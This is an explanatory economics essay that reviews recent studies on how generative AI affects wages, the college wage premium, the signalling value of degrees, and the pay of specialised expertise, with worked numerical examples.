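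The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard found no fall in employment at workplaces that encouraged AI, so the two studies' findings differ on jobs but match on pay. Denmark's central bank published the later study, and one of its governors suggested that the people these firms would otherwise have hired had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). If the firms were producing as much as before with fewer people, the gain went to their owners or customers. However, about half of the firms that had adopted AI said it had not yet been profitable.

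### Whether exposed occupations pay less

Azar and colleagues compared US occupations by exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT, in office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services. They did not observe who used AI. In government data, median pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure, where AI could help with most tasks, had fallen by 4.9% by 2025 relative to one at the 10th percentile. In the Revelio data, which run to June 2026, the relative fall was 8.7% for advertised pay and 10.8% for starting pay. Pay for new jobs should change more, since employers can lower an offer more easily than an existing salary.

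These falls are relative, so pay in an exposed occupation could have risen, but by less than elsewhere. Because many exposed jobs employ graduates, a relative fall could also narrow the college wage premium. By 2026, starting pay was down about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no clear change for senior ones. Junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as younger ones. The overall fall of 10.8% is larger than the fall at any level of seniority, so part of it may come from exposed occupations shifting their hiring toward junior positions, rather than from lower pay for the same position.

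Changes in the market for remote work that were unrelated to AI could have lowered pay in these occupations after 2022, since many exposed jobs can be done from home. To account for this, the researchers measured how many advertisements for each occupation offered remote work before ChatGPT. They then estimated the effect of AI exposure while allowing pay in remote-friendly occupations to follow a separate path from year to year. Without this adjustment, the estimated fall in pay is slightly larger in the government data and slightly smaller in the Revelio data, so remote work does not seem to explain it.

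Higher interest rates are another possible explanation for the fall in starting pay, because they hurt some industries and firms more than others. Azar and colleagues therefore compared occupations within the same industry and year in the government data, and within the same firm and year in the Revelio data. If expensive credit forces a software company to hold down everyone's pay, programmers and receptionists are both affected and the comparison between them doesn't change. But the company might cut back on programmers in particular, so the researchers also compared jobs within the same occupation, using small differences in the mix of specialties between firms and cities. The estimated fall in starting pay was larger in this comparison.

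The direction of the result is therefore fairly certain, but its size is not. The researchers weighted the government data to make more and less exposed occupations comparable, and without those weights the estimate is only about a quarter as large. They also found no statistically detectable fall in employment, but their data do not rule out a large one. Their figures for 2025 imply a fall of about 5%, with a margin of error from a 22% fall to a 16% rise. Meng and Chen raise a similar problem with other US studies that found no job losses. They re-estimated two of those studies and could not rule out that all the time AI saves had turned into lower employment.

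Workers in exposed jobs also changed employers less often. The share who moved straight to another job in a given year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. There was no matching rise in people leaving work for long periods.

### Why the Danish and US findings differ

Both findings could be correct, because the studies make different comparisons. The Danish study compares AI users with non-users in the same occupation. If AI lowered the going rate for every copywriter, whether or not they used it, both groups would lose equally and the Danish study would show no effect. The US study compares whole occupations, so it would detect that loss.

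Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that AI has lowered pay across whole occupations in Denmark. The 11 occupations they studied earned a steady 20% of the country's total pay before and after ChatGPT's release, and 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings. This is good evidence up to the end of 2024, but most of the fall in US starting pay came later. The Revelio estimates imply a fall of about 4% by 2024 and 10.8% by 2026.

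Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the US government data already show a fall of 6.7% in 2024. The countries may differ, or the US estimate may include something besides AI. The Danish finding is more reliable because it is based on records of what the same people did and earned, but it is narrower. It covers only whether using AI raises a worker's pay relative to colleagues who don't use it.

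### Wage-setting power

Fewer moves between jobs could matter for pay because outside offers are what force an employer to pay well. An employer has *wage-setting power* if it can pay less than a worker's output is worth without losing too many staff. The usual formula is:

pay = output value × e/(1 + e)

Here *output value* is what one more worker would add to the firm's revenue, and *e* is the percentage by which the firm's workforce would grow if it raised pay by 1%. If *e* is very large, many workers would leave over a small difference in pay, so pay is close to output value.

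Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $40 an hour and *e* is 4. To attract a 101st, it must offer $40.10. If it pays everyone the same, raising the other 100 by 10 cents each costs another $10. The new worker therefore costs about $50 an hour, and the firm will hire only someone who adds at least that much. Pay is $50 × 4/5 = $40. If workers had fewer alternatives and *e* were 3, pay would be $50 × 3/4 = $37.50.

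Now suppose AI raises the value of the worker's output by 5%, to $52.50. If *e* stays at 4, pay also rises by 5%, to $42. But if *e* falls to 3, pay drops to about $39.40, and the worker earns less than before despite producing more.

Azar and colleagues estimated *e* from how much less often people leave firms that pay more, assuming that higher pay attracts new workers as strongly as it keeps existing ones. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, *e* fell from 10.3 before ChatGPT to 5.9 afterward. The researchers take this as a sign that employers gained power over exposed workers, but call the calculation illustrative.

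However, *e* also fell in the least exposed fifth, from 3.7 to 2.7. According to the formula, those changes would cut pay by about 6% in the most exposed jobs and 7% in the least exposed. Employers' power to set wages may well have grown nearly everywhere, so it can't by itself explain why exposed occupations fell behind. A simpler explanation is that employers wanted less of the work AI can do, which would lower pay directly and leave workers with fewer outside offers.

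### Whether a mandate strengthens the employer's hand

Nobody has measured *e* before and after a mandate, so the case rests mostly on reasoning. A mandate could make it harder to leave if staff spend their days learning an in-house system that no other firm uses, like the Chinese medical-device company's assistant. It also lets the employer see how much time AI saves. A worker who uses AI by choice and finishes early can simply not mention it, but once software logs her use, her manager can give her more to do. The workload of the Chinese cartoon designers who had to use AI doubled.

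Experience with a common tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot has the opposite effect, because it is useful almost anywhere. An employer that pays for staff to become good at it also makes them more attractive to rivals. If people dislike being told to use AI, a mandate also makes the job less attractive, so the employer may have to offer more to keep them. This pressure weakens as mandates spread, because workers can't avoid AI by quitting if the next employer requires it too. The first firms to impose a mandate may therefore have to compensate workers for it when later ones don't.

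The closest evidence on mandates comes from the Danish employers that encouraged AI use. Workers there who used AI saw no gain in pay, and colleagues who didn't use it did about as well as non-users elsewhere. This is only weak evidence about mandates, since those workers could decline to use AI. A mandate is most likely to hurt people who already use AI well, because any extra pay they earn for that skill depends on their colleagues lacking it. They could lose that extra pay even if their employer's power to set wages stayed the same.

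## The return to a degree

The pay advantage of graduates over other workers has shrunk, as one would expect, because graduates hold many of the office jobs in which US pay has fallen behind since 2022. AI seems to be only part of the reason. Whether a degree is still worth getting depends on what it costs as well as how much it adds to pay.

### Premium, private return and social return

The *college wage premium* is the gap in average pay between workers with a degree and workers with only secondary schooling. The *private return* is what one student gains from a degree after subtracting her costs, the largest of which is usually the wages she gives up while studying. The *social return* adds the gains and losses of everyone else, such as the taxpayers who cover part of the fees.

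Take a student who could earn $40,000 a year straight from school. Graduates earn 75% more, or $70,000. Four years of study cost her $15,000 a year in fees and $40,000 a year in lost pay, $220,000 in all. If she then earns an extra $30,000 a year for 40 years, the degree does as well as an investment that yields 11.4% a year. Now cut the premium to 65%. The degree brings in an extra $26,000 a year and yields about 10%, which is still a good investment. (The sums ignore taxes and assume that pay stays flat over a career.)

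By the same calculation, a student whose degree would add only $8,000 a year would get a yield of about 2%. She could not have worked this out from the average premium.

The premium also doesn't measure how much a degree raises a person's earnings, since people who go to university might have earned more anyway. Researchers can better isolate the effect of education by studying changes in school-leaving laws, which keep some people in school who would otherwise have left. Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera (2026), in *Education and Earnings in Europe*, used such reforms in 16 countries and found that an extra year of education raises earnings substantially. They cite reviews of similar research that put the gain at about 10% a year.

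Sometimes the college premium falls because the mix of graduates changes. *Why is the College Premium Falling?* (Guanziroli, Jou and Rache, 2026) studies Brazil, where a growing share of graduates came from newer, lower-ranked universities. The premium fell, but the return to skill rose by 24% over 16 years.

The social return is harder to estimate. *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025) cites an estimate that rising education accounts for 45% of the growth in world income per head since 1980, which would make the social return very large. For some degrees, it could still be lower than the private return. If a degree only moves its holder ahead of other applicants, her gain comes at their expense, and society loses the cost of her studies.

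### How supply and demand set the premium

Economists often describe the premium as the outcome of a race. New technology makes employers want more graduates, and universities turn out more of them. In its simplest form:

log relative wage = (1/σ) × (log relative demand − log relative supply)

*Relative wage* is graduates' average pay divided by other workers' pay, and *relative supply* is the hours graduates work divided by the hours others work. *Relative demand* is the relative supply at which both groups would earn the same. σ (sigma) measures how easily employers can replace graduates with other workers. If σ is high, a small difference in pay makes employers switch, so changes in supply or demand barely affect the premium.

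In a hypothetical country where graduates work half of all hours, their relative supply is 1. If relative demand is 4 and σ is 2.5, the log relative wage is ln 4 ÷ 2.5 = 0.55. Since e^0.55 is about 1.74, graduates earn 74% more than other workers. If relative supply rises by 10% and demand doesn't change, the premium drops to 68%. If demand also rises by 10%, the premium stays at 74%. If demand instead falls by 10% while supply rises by 10%, the premium drops to 61%.

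Researchers can observe pay and supply, but not demand. They calculate demand as whatever number makes the equation balance, so the result depends heavily on σ. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) estimates σ in the United States at about 2.5 for 1961–1996 and about 6 for 1997–2023. The later estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 3 to more than 30.

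### The fall since 2022

Azar and colleagues, who found that pay in exposed US occupations had fallen behind, also examined how much of the decline in the college wage premium this could explain. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, their 2026 paper, reports that the log premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the abstract in a post of the same name on the blog Marginal Revolution.

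Graduates earned about 87% more per hour than other workers in 2022 and about 78% more in 2026. This drop returns the premium to its mid-1990s level, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026). The comparison group is everyone without a bachelor's degree, so these figures aren't directly comparable with premiums measured against people who only finished secondary school.

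After inflation, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2% over the four years, while hourly pay for workers without degrees rose by about 3.3%. Roughly three-fifths of the narrowing of the pay gap therefore came from those raises, which did graduates no harm.

Azar and his co-authors link about 28% of the fall to AI exposure. By 2026, going from an occupation with no exposure to one with full exposure had lowered log wages by 0.086, compared with 2022. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 and the average non-graduate's 0.302. The effect on the premium is:

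(0.473 − 0.302) × (−0.086) = −0.0147

The total fall was 0.051, from 0.626 to 0.575, and 0.0147 is 29% of that. The difference from 28% is presumably due to rounding. Without this effect, graduates would have earned about 80% more than other workers in 2026 instead of 78%.

The effect is small partly because many workers without a degree are also highly exposed to AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that 37% of workers in the most exposed quarter have no bachelor's degree. Many of them do office and administrative work.

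The authors rightly describe these patterns as noncausal. The figure of −0.086 is based on exposure to AI rather than use of it, so it also reflects anything else that held back pay in the same occupations after 2022, such as higher interest rates or the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. Some of the deterioration may also have started too early for AI to be the cause, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) suggests.

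Cowen, who is more sceptical than the authors, wrote "I do not see AI as driving these changes" but gave no reasons. Even if the authors' estimate is correct, about 70% of the fall has some other cause.

### Explanations older than generative AI

The pay premium for a bachelor's degree stopped growing long before ChatGPT. Bengali and colleagues compared full-time workers with exactly a bachelor's degree to those with exactly a high school diploma. The gap in weekly pay grew from about 47% in 1961 to 75% in 2023, but most of the growth came between 1980 and 2000. Since then, the gap has moved between about 67% and 80%.

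A model that fits the years up to 1996 overpredicts the 2023 premium by about 25 log points. (A *log point* is 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, or about 1% for small changes.) The main reason is that growth in demand for graduates slowed. Before accounting for the growing supply of graduates, demand raised the premium by about 2 log points a year in the earlier period, but by only about half a point a year after 1996. By the researchers' preferred estimate, demand began lowering the premium around 2010. Consistent with this, the number of job advertisements specifying a degree has fallen since 2010 relative to the number specifying a high school diploma.

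The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) likewise dates the slowdown to about 2000. It suggests that technical change may no longer favour graduates, so a further rise in their numbers would probably lower the premium.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim by Azar and his co-authors that relative demand had never fallen for several years in a row since 1914. Part of the disagreement may arise because Bengali and colleagues let σ rise over time and count the effect as weaker demand, which makes a decline before 2022 easier to find. Estimates of demand after 2022 also depend heavily on σ. If the relative supply of graduates grew by 8 log points between 2022 and 2026, the fall in the premium implies no drop in relative demand with a σ of 1.5, a drop of about 5% with a σ of 2.5, and a drop of about 20% with a σ of 6.

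Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025), in *New Technologies and the College Premium*, offer an explanation for why demand for graduates slowed while computers kept improving. They argue that graduates learn to use new technologies faster than other workers, but that this lead fades as each technology becomes standardised and easier to use. The premium is therefore high when many new technologies are arriving at once. According to a 2026 version of the paper, *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, the creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. In the researchers' model, the speed-up raises the premium by 32%, and the slowdown begins to reverse that rise in the 2010s. The model also explains why the premium rose mainly in cities, and why it rose for young workers before older ones.

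In this theory, generative AI could raise or lower the premium. It is new, which should favour fast learners, but anyone who can type a sentence can use a chatbot. An employer that requires everyone to use AI and trains them to do so would probably end graduates' head start sooner than one that leaves people to learn it on their own.

A slow weakening of demand can explain why the premium stopped rising, but it doesn't explain a drop of five log points in four years as well. Something faster must also have happened, and one candidate is a strong market for low-paid work. Bengali and colleagues mention research by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, who found that less educated workers got faster raises during the pandemic and the early recovery. That would fit the fall in the premium, since raises for non-graduates accounted for a large part of it, although Bengali and colleagues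 saw no such narrowing of pay gaps in their own data on weekly pay up to 2023. AI is another candidate, and both could have contributed.

### Pay for schooling within an occupation

The 28% estimate covers only pay differences between occupations, so it would miss a fall in the extra pay that schooling brings among people who do the same job. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero looked for such a fall in US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

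Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay among people in the same exposed occupation. Afterward the figure was 6.9, while in the least exposed occupations it stayed at 1.7. The difference-in-differences estimate is a fall of 0.55 log points, or about 7% of the earlier return to a year of schooling in exposed occupations. For two colleagues in an exposed occupation whose schooling differs by four years, the pay gap would narrow from about 35% to 32%.

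The researchers think this happens because schooling mostly supplies knowledge that someone can write down, and AI now supplies that too. Suppose a worker's output is proportional to the textbook knowledge they can bring to a task. One colleague has more schooling and brings 120 units, while the other brings 100, so the first produces 20% more. If both get an assistant that adds 100 units, they have 220 and 200, and the gap shrinks to 10%. Both are more productive, but the extra schooling now gives the first colleague a smaller relative advantage.

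If that is how it works, a mandate could narrow the gap further, because better-educated workers might be the only ones who use AI when it is optional. But the study covers exposure to AI, not use of it, so it can't show whether this happens.

The return to schooling showed no unusual trend before ChatGPT's release and fell in the first year after it. That timing fits an effect of AI, but the fall came surprisingly early, when few employers had reorganised any work around the technology. Employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do, or something else may have affected these occupations at the same time. The researchers found no similar break at the start of the pandemic, which rules out the pandemic as the cause.

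US statistics also omit the exact pay of very high earners, who made up about 12% of the exposed group before ChatGPT. Applying one cut-off rule to all years barely changes the estimate, to −0.53. Using the Census Bureau's substitute values for the omitted pay moves the estimate closer to zero in the later years. The fall is probably real, but I am not confident of its exact size.

Evidence from China is similar. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that the wage gain associated with AI exposure shrinks as education rises.

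### What a degree tells an employer

Employers also pay graduates more because a degree can be a *signal* of ability. It works as a signal if earning it takes less effort and money for capable students than for others. The economist Michael Spence set out this idea in 1973.

Suppose employers would pay a capable worker $70,000 a year and a less capable one $50,000, if they could tell them apart. Spread over a career, a degree costs capable students the equivalent of $15,000 a year. Less capable students have to work much harder to pass, so it costs them the equivalent of $25,000. A capable student who gets the degree ends up with $55,000 a year, more than the $50,000 she would earn without it. A less capable student would end up with $45,000, so she doesn't enrol. Employers can then use the degree to identify capable workers, even if students learned nothing from it.

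Once AI can write a decent essay, the two costs fall to $4,000 and $8,000. Everyone enrols, so the degree no longer distinguishes anyone, and if the two groups are the same size, employers pay all graduates $60,000. Capable workers earn less than before, though they also spend less effort. In this simple version, society as a whole is better off because students waste less effort proving themselves. But real employers use the information a degree provides to put people in suitable jobs, so they are worse off without it.

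But AI need not ruin the signal, which depends on the difference between the two groups' costs. If AI had cut the costs to $10,000 for capable students and $21,000 for the others, only capable students would still enrol, and they would prove their ability at a lower cost.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models cases like these in which companies sell the AI. In one case, better tools for both groups leave society worse off, even though employers can still tell everyone apart. This can happen if capable people have to produce more and more work to stay ahead. The closest earlier model, by Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), combines a market where workers both signal their ability and build skills with an industry that sells AI tokens. Skill-building matters because a student who has AI do her coursework may lose the learning as well as the signal.

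In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without optional access to ChatGPT. The researchers already knew each person's expertise, so they could check whether employers and investors judged it correctly. Access to ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike, and raised screening errors by 4–9%. Evaluators also wanted more of the costlier checks, such as background investigations.

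In the model, the result depends on whether AI helps experts or novices more. If an expert's pitch scores 8 and a novice's scores 4, and AI adds 1 point for the expert and 4 for the novice, the scores become 9 and 8 and are hard to tell apart. If AI instead adds 3 points for the expert and 1 for the novice, the gap grows from 4 points to 6. On average, novices gained slightly more, but the difference was only just larger than chance might produce. Among people from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more, and employers and investors judged this group more accurately when its members could use AI.

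Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a large online job platform that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access wrote letters that matched the job advertisement more closely and got more callbacks. After the tool was introduced, the correlation between a closely matched letter and a callback fell by 51%, and employers paid more attention to work histories. In two field experiments on cover letters, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weak applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because it mainly improved the standard parts that recruiters care little about.

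*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) simulates a market in which employers lose written applications as a signal and see only applicants' prices and observable characteristics, and hiring becomes far less meritocratic. Signals that take no effort to send also lose their value without AI. MIT IDE's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring* describes a job platform where workers could mark themselves as available for 30 or more hours a week. Eventually 88.6% did so, however busy they were, and the mark meant almost nothing.

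None of these studies tested degrees, which take years to earn and are much harder to fake than a cover letter. Licon argues in *AI May, Paradoxically, Increase Demand for Higher Ed* that signals that are hard to obtain gain value when easy ones become common. *What we learn from Freelancer.com about labour market signalling* (2026) argues the opposite, that AI makes qualifications and grades less informative too. I think the effect will differ between universities. A degree based on supervised exams should keep its value as a signal, and may gain some as cover letters lose theirs, but a degree based on essays written at home could lose a lot of its value.

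An employer that requires AI use also needs to know how well applicants work with AI. Coursework done with AI might show that quite well. But if nearly everyone does equally good work with AI, the employer has little reason to pay extra for people who did better without it.

### Subjects and graduate degrees

An average premium can hide large differences between subjects. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. This is evidence on exposure, and the subjects closest to AI are also close to the technology industry. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) concludes that new research linking subjects to jobs and pay strengthens the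 case that AI plays a role, but doesn't rule out the correction in technology hiring as a cause.

How long such a loss lasts matters a lot to a student choosing a subject. If the student in the first example earned 13% less than $70,000 for her whole career, the yield on her degree would fall from 11.4% to about 8%. If her pay recovered after five years, the yield would be about 10%. It is too early to tell from new graduates' pay which case is closer to the truth.

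Graduate degrees have a smaller margin for a fall in returns, because the student gives up a graduate's salary. For someone earning $70,000, a two-year master's degree with fees of $20,000 a year costs $180,000, including lost pay. If each year of study raises her pay by 7.5 log points, the rate in exposed occupations before ChatGPT, she earns about $11,300 more a year and needs 16 years to break even. At 6.9 log points, she needs a little over 17 years.

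That example treats every year of schooling alike and assumes she stays in the same occupation. A law or medical degree opens a new occupation, and its value depends mostly on what that occupation pays. *Pricing the Graduate Ladder* (Turner, 2026) covers how researchers should count years and degrees at this level.

### Whether students are responding

If a degree or a subject pays less, fewer students should choose it. The number of graduates entering the US workforce kept growing between 2022 and 2026, but this growth is weak evidence of how students have reacted to AI. Students who finished a four-year degree in spring 2026 normally started it in autumn 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They could have changed subject later, but they had already decided to enrol. The first full class to choose university after ChatGPT's release will graduate in 2027.

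Even a large drop in enrolment would restore the premium very slowly. If careers last 40 years, each year's graduates make up about a fortieth of all working graduates. Each year of 10% lower enrolment would therefore eventually reduce the supply of graduates by about 0.25%. With σ at 2.5, that would raise the premium by 0.1 log points a year, so undoing the fall since 2022 would take about 50 years.

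Enrollment in a single subject can adjust faster than degree enrollment overall, because students can switch subjects without giving up on a degree. Too many may switch, because they choose by what graduates earn now but start work about four years later, alongside everyone else who made the same choice. If many leave computer science because starting pay has dropped, those who stay could be scarce when they graduate, though AI could also have taken over more of the work by then.

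## The value of specialised expertise

A degree is one route to expertise, which is the ability to do valuable tasks that most workers cannot do without long training. An ability has to be useful and scarce to earn high pay. In *Expertise*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two jobs that consist largely of preventing collisions. The median crossing guard in the United States earns $36,370 a year, and the median air traffic controller earns $137,380. Crossing guards save lives too, but most adults could do the job with very little training.

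Expertise overlaps with education, experience and credentials, but someone can have any of these without the others. Education is time spent studying, and experience is time spent doing the job. A cashier with twenty years of experience may know little that a new colleague couldn't learn in a month. A credential is a document, such as a degree or licence, that certifies someone's ability or permits them to practise. Electricians have a lot of expertise but seldom a university degree. If AI could find electrical faults, an electrician's skill at finding them would be worth less, even though their experience and licence hadn't changed.

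### Which tasks a machine takes over

Economists have usually asked how many of a job's tasks a machine can do. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, the paper behind the lecture, ask whether those are the job's easy tasks or its hard ones. Their model works like this:

1. A job is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in the job has to do all the tasks that machines don't.
2. Tasks run from easy to hard on a single scale, and a worker who can do one task can also do every easier one.
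3. The hardest task left to people therefore determines who can enter the job.
4. When a machine takes over a task, workers no longer need the skill for it and have more time for the rest.

In this model, automation always raises output per worker, which tends to raise pay, but it can also open the job to people who couldn't do it before, which tends to lower pay.

In a hypothetical example, a job has four tasks of difficulty 2, 4, 6 and 8, each filling a quarter of the day. The abilities of 100 workers are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Only the 20 with an ability of 8 or more can do the hardest task. All 20 take the job and earn $40 an hour.

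Now a machine takes over one task at no cost. Workers divide their day among the other three tasks, so each produces a third more. Suppose that customers buy 2% more whenever the price falls by 1%, and that all the revenue goes to the workers. Then:

hourly pay = $40 × √(output per worker ÷ number of workers)

Both quantities are relative to where they started, so a third more output counts as 4/3 and twice as many workers counts as 2.

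| | Tasks left | Average difficulty | Qualified workers | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 20 | $40 |
| Machine does the easiest task | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 20 | $46 |
| Machine does the hardest task | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 40 | $33 |

The last row assumes that all 40 qualified people take the job. If only 5 of the 20 newcomers took it, the workforce would grow by a quarter, which is less than the growth in output per worker, so pay would still rise slightly. Losing the hardest task therefore lowers pay only if enough newcomers take the job.

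Pay also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If they bought only 0.5% more for each 1% cut in price, pay would drop to $30 even when the machine did the easiest task, because the extra output would lower the price so much. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming that demand for every job's output responds strongly to price.

### How the example differs from the paper

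In the paper's formal model, machines take over the tasks that require expertise in order, from easiest to hardest. Each job also includes some tasks that anyone can do and no machine takes over. Pay in a job rises as machines approach its hardest task, then drops suddenly when they reach it, because anyone can then do what is left. A machine that took task 8 and left tasks 4 and 6 to people would break this order. According to the paper, the model's general structure allows automation in any order, so the last row of the table extends the paper's idea to a case it does not work out.

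The row in which the machine does the easiest task fits the paper, including the unchanged number of workers. In the model, a job that still needs expertise keeps a constant workforce, and its employment falls only relative to jobs that have just opened to everyone.

Removing a job's simpler tasks does not by itself reduce the number of workers who qualify, because anyone who could do task 8 before can still do it afterward. The pool would shrink only if the job also gained a harder task. With an added task of difficulty 9, for example, only 10 workers would qualify. This condition is easy to miss in Autor and Thompson's less technical essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, which says that fewer workers may qualify once software has taken over a job's simpler tasks.

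The model also uses the difficulty of a job's hardest task, while the data use the average difficulty of all its tasks. When the machine takes task 2, the average rises from 5 to 6 while the hardest task stays at 8. The job would therefore count as more expert in the data, although it is no harder to enter.

### What happened to US jobs after 1980

To measure expertise, Autor and Thompson used official US job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description are, based on word counts from school and college texts. "Elasticity" scores high because it is uncommon and mostly appears in economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it could appear in writing on almost any subject, so it is weaker evidence of expertise.

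They then used a language model to match tasks by meaning. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for instance, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering it into a computer.

The scores are crude. Managers' tasks get fairly low expertise scores because their descriptions are vague, such as "prepare plans". Higher scores go with higher pay in most groups of occupations, as they should, but with lower pay among managers.

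Across 303 occupations, one standard deviation more expertise was associated with 16 log points more pay in 1980 and 31 in 2018. (Proofreaders and electricians are about 1.3 standard deviations apart.) These figures fall to 14 and 17 when comparing occupations with similarly educated workers, and to 7 and 12 when also comparing within broad occupational groups. The authors' essay mistakenly presents the unadjusted range, 16–31%, as the adjusted one. Expertise still predicts pay after accounting for education, but less strongly than the essay suggests.

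The more important test concerns change over time. If an occupation's expertise score rose by 0.1 standard deviations in a decade, its pay grew about 1.8% more than otherwise expected and its employment about 5% less. A 10% increase in the number of tasks went with about 3% more pay and 14% more employment. The authors expected this pattern because more tasks increase demand for workers, which raises both pay and employment, while harder tasks limit who can do the job, which raises pay but reduces employment. But changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations.

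Because something other than automation could have changed both the tasks and the pay, the researchers predicted how each job would change from the routine tasks it contained in 1977. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks that year and less than a third by 2018. Pay fell behind in jobs where they had been the harder part of the work and pulled ahead where they had been the easier part. The evidence on employment is weaker. The matching prediction failed in the full sample and held only after the researchers dropped four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators.

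The paper's main illustration compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over the accounting clerks' bookkeeping chores and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their hourly pay after inflation rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost their pricing and record-keeping tasks and kept the counting and shelf-stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million over the same period, and their hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

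The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Firms may have needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping, so they employed fewer clerks as each one worked faster. The rise in clerks' pay could also come partly from less skilled clerks leaving, which would raise the average even if no individual's pay increased. The paper's data are not precise enough to separate this effect from higher pay for the same person. Inventory clerks are better evidence for the model. Online retail increased demand for warehouse work, which should have pushed their pay up, so a large inflow of workers is a good explanation for why it fell.

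Taxi drivers used to need to know a city's streets, until satellite navigation made that knowledge common. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* quotes Thompson as saying that the result was lower wages but many more drivers. According to the lecture's figures, however, pay fell only relative to other occupations. Between 2000 and 2018, drivers' hourly pay rose by about 4%, compared with about 6% in other occupations, while the number of drivers grew to about two and a half times its earlier level. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber also let people drive passengers without a traditional taxi licence, which would have brought in new drivers even if they had needed to learn the streets.

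### Generative AI can take the hard tasks first

Older software could do only tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. Generative AI learns from examples, so it can also pick up skills that experts have but can't explain. It won't necessarily automate a job's easy tasks first, so the last row of the table is more relevant to it than to office computers.

The same AI tool can affect two people in one profession differently. In their essay, Autor and Thompson take the case of software engineers. Writing routine code is among a senior engineer's easier tasks, so handing it to AI leaves more time for design. For a junior engineer it is the hardest part of the job. The model therefore predicts higher pay for seniors and lower pay for juniors, though more people should be able to enter at the bottom. (Junior hiring has not followed this prediction in any simple way.)

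Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe AI's effect as a race between productivity and scarcity. AI raises what each worker produces, but also lowers the expertise needed to enter many occupations. They estimate the second effect by having language models rate tasks from official job descriptions. These estimates measure exposure, or how AI could change entry requirements, rather than what employers have done with those requirements.

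### The argument that experts' pay will fall

One common argument about AI and experts runs as follows:

1. AI lets novices do work that used to require an expert.
2. Clients and employers accept that work in place of an expert's.
3. Enough novices take it up to make the ability common.
4. So experts' pay falls.

The early experiments mostly supported the claim about novices. In the customer-support study described earlier, novices gained more than twice as much as the average agent. According to Autor and Thompson, the tool worked by helping new agents master the job sooner. In the trial of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), on tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the model improved the scores of below-average performers by 43% and those of above-average performers by 17%.

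Later findings are less uniform. In Cowgill and colleagues' study of pitches, ChatGPT helped novices barely more than experts. At the software company that set out to double its output, heavy AI users gained far more than light ones, and early adopters had already been ahead of their colleagues. AI has therefore narrowed the gap most consistently on short, well-defined tasks, and much less consistently in jobs where people choose what to use it for.

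Producing work similar to an expert's is also not enough if clients won't accept it. Similarly, better cover letters did not get weak applicants more interviews. An expert's clients may be paying for advice on what to ask for, and a well-written document doesn't replace that advice.

So far, pay has moved in nearly the opposite direction from the argument's conclusion. In the AI-exposed US occupations that Azar and colleagues studied, starting pay fell for junior positions but not for senior ones. That fits the example of the engineers better than it fits a general collapse in the value of expertise, though the evidence is about exposure to AI rather than use of it.

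### The argument that experts' pay will rise

The opposite argument starts from AI's mistakes:

1. AI makes errors that are costly to someone.
2. Only experts can find them.
3. AI produces so much work that demand for checking grows.
4. So experts' pay rises.

An experiment with small business owners in Kenya supports the idea that judgement matters. Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some of them an AI adviser based on GPT-4. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. One explanation is that the stronger owners were better at telling good suggestions from bad. If so, requiring everyone to follow AI's advice could hurt the people a mandate is meant to help.

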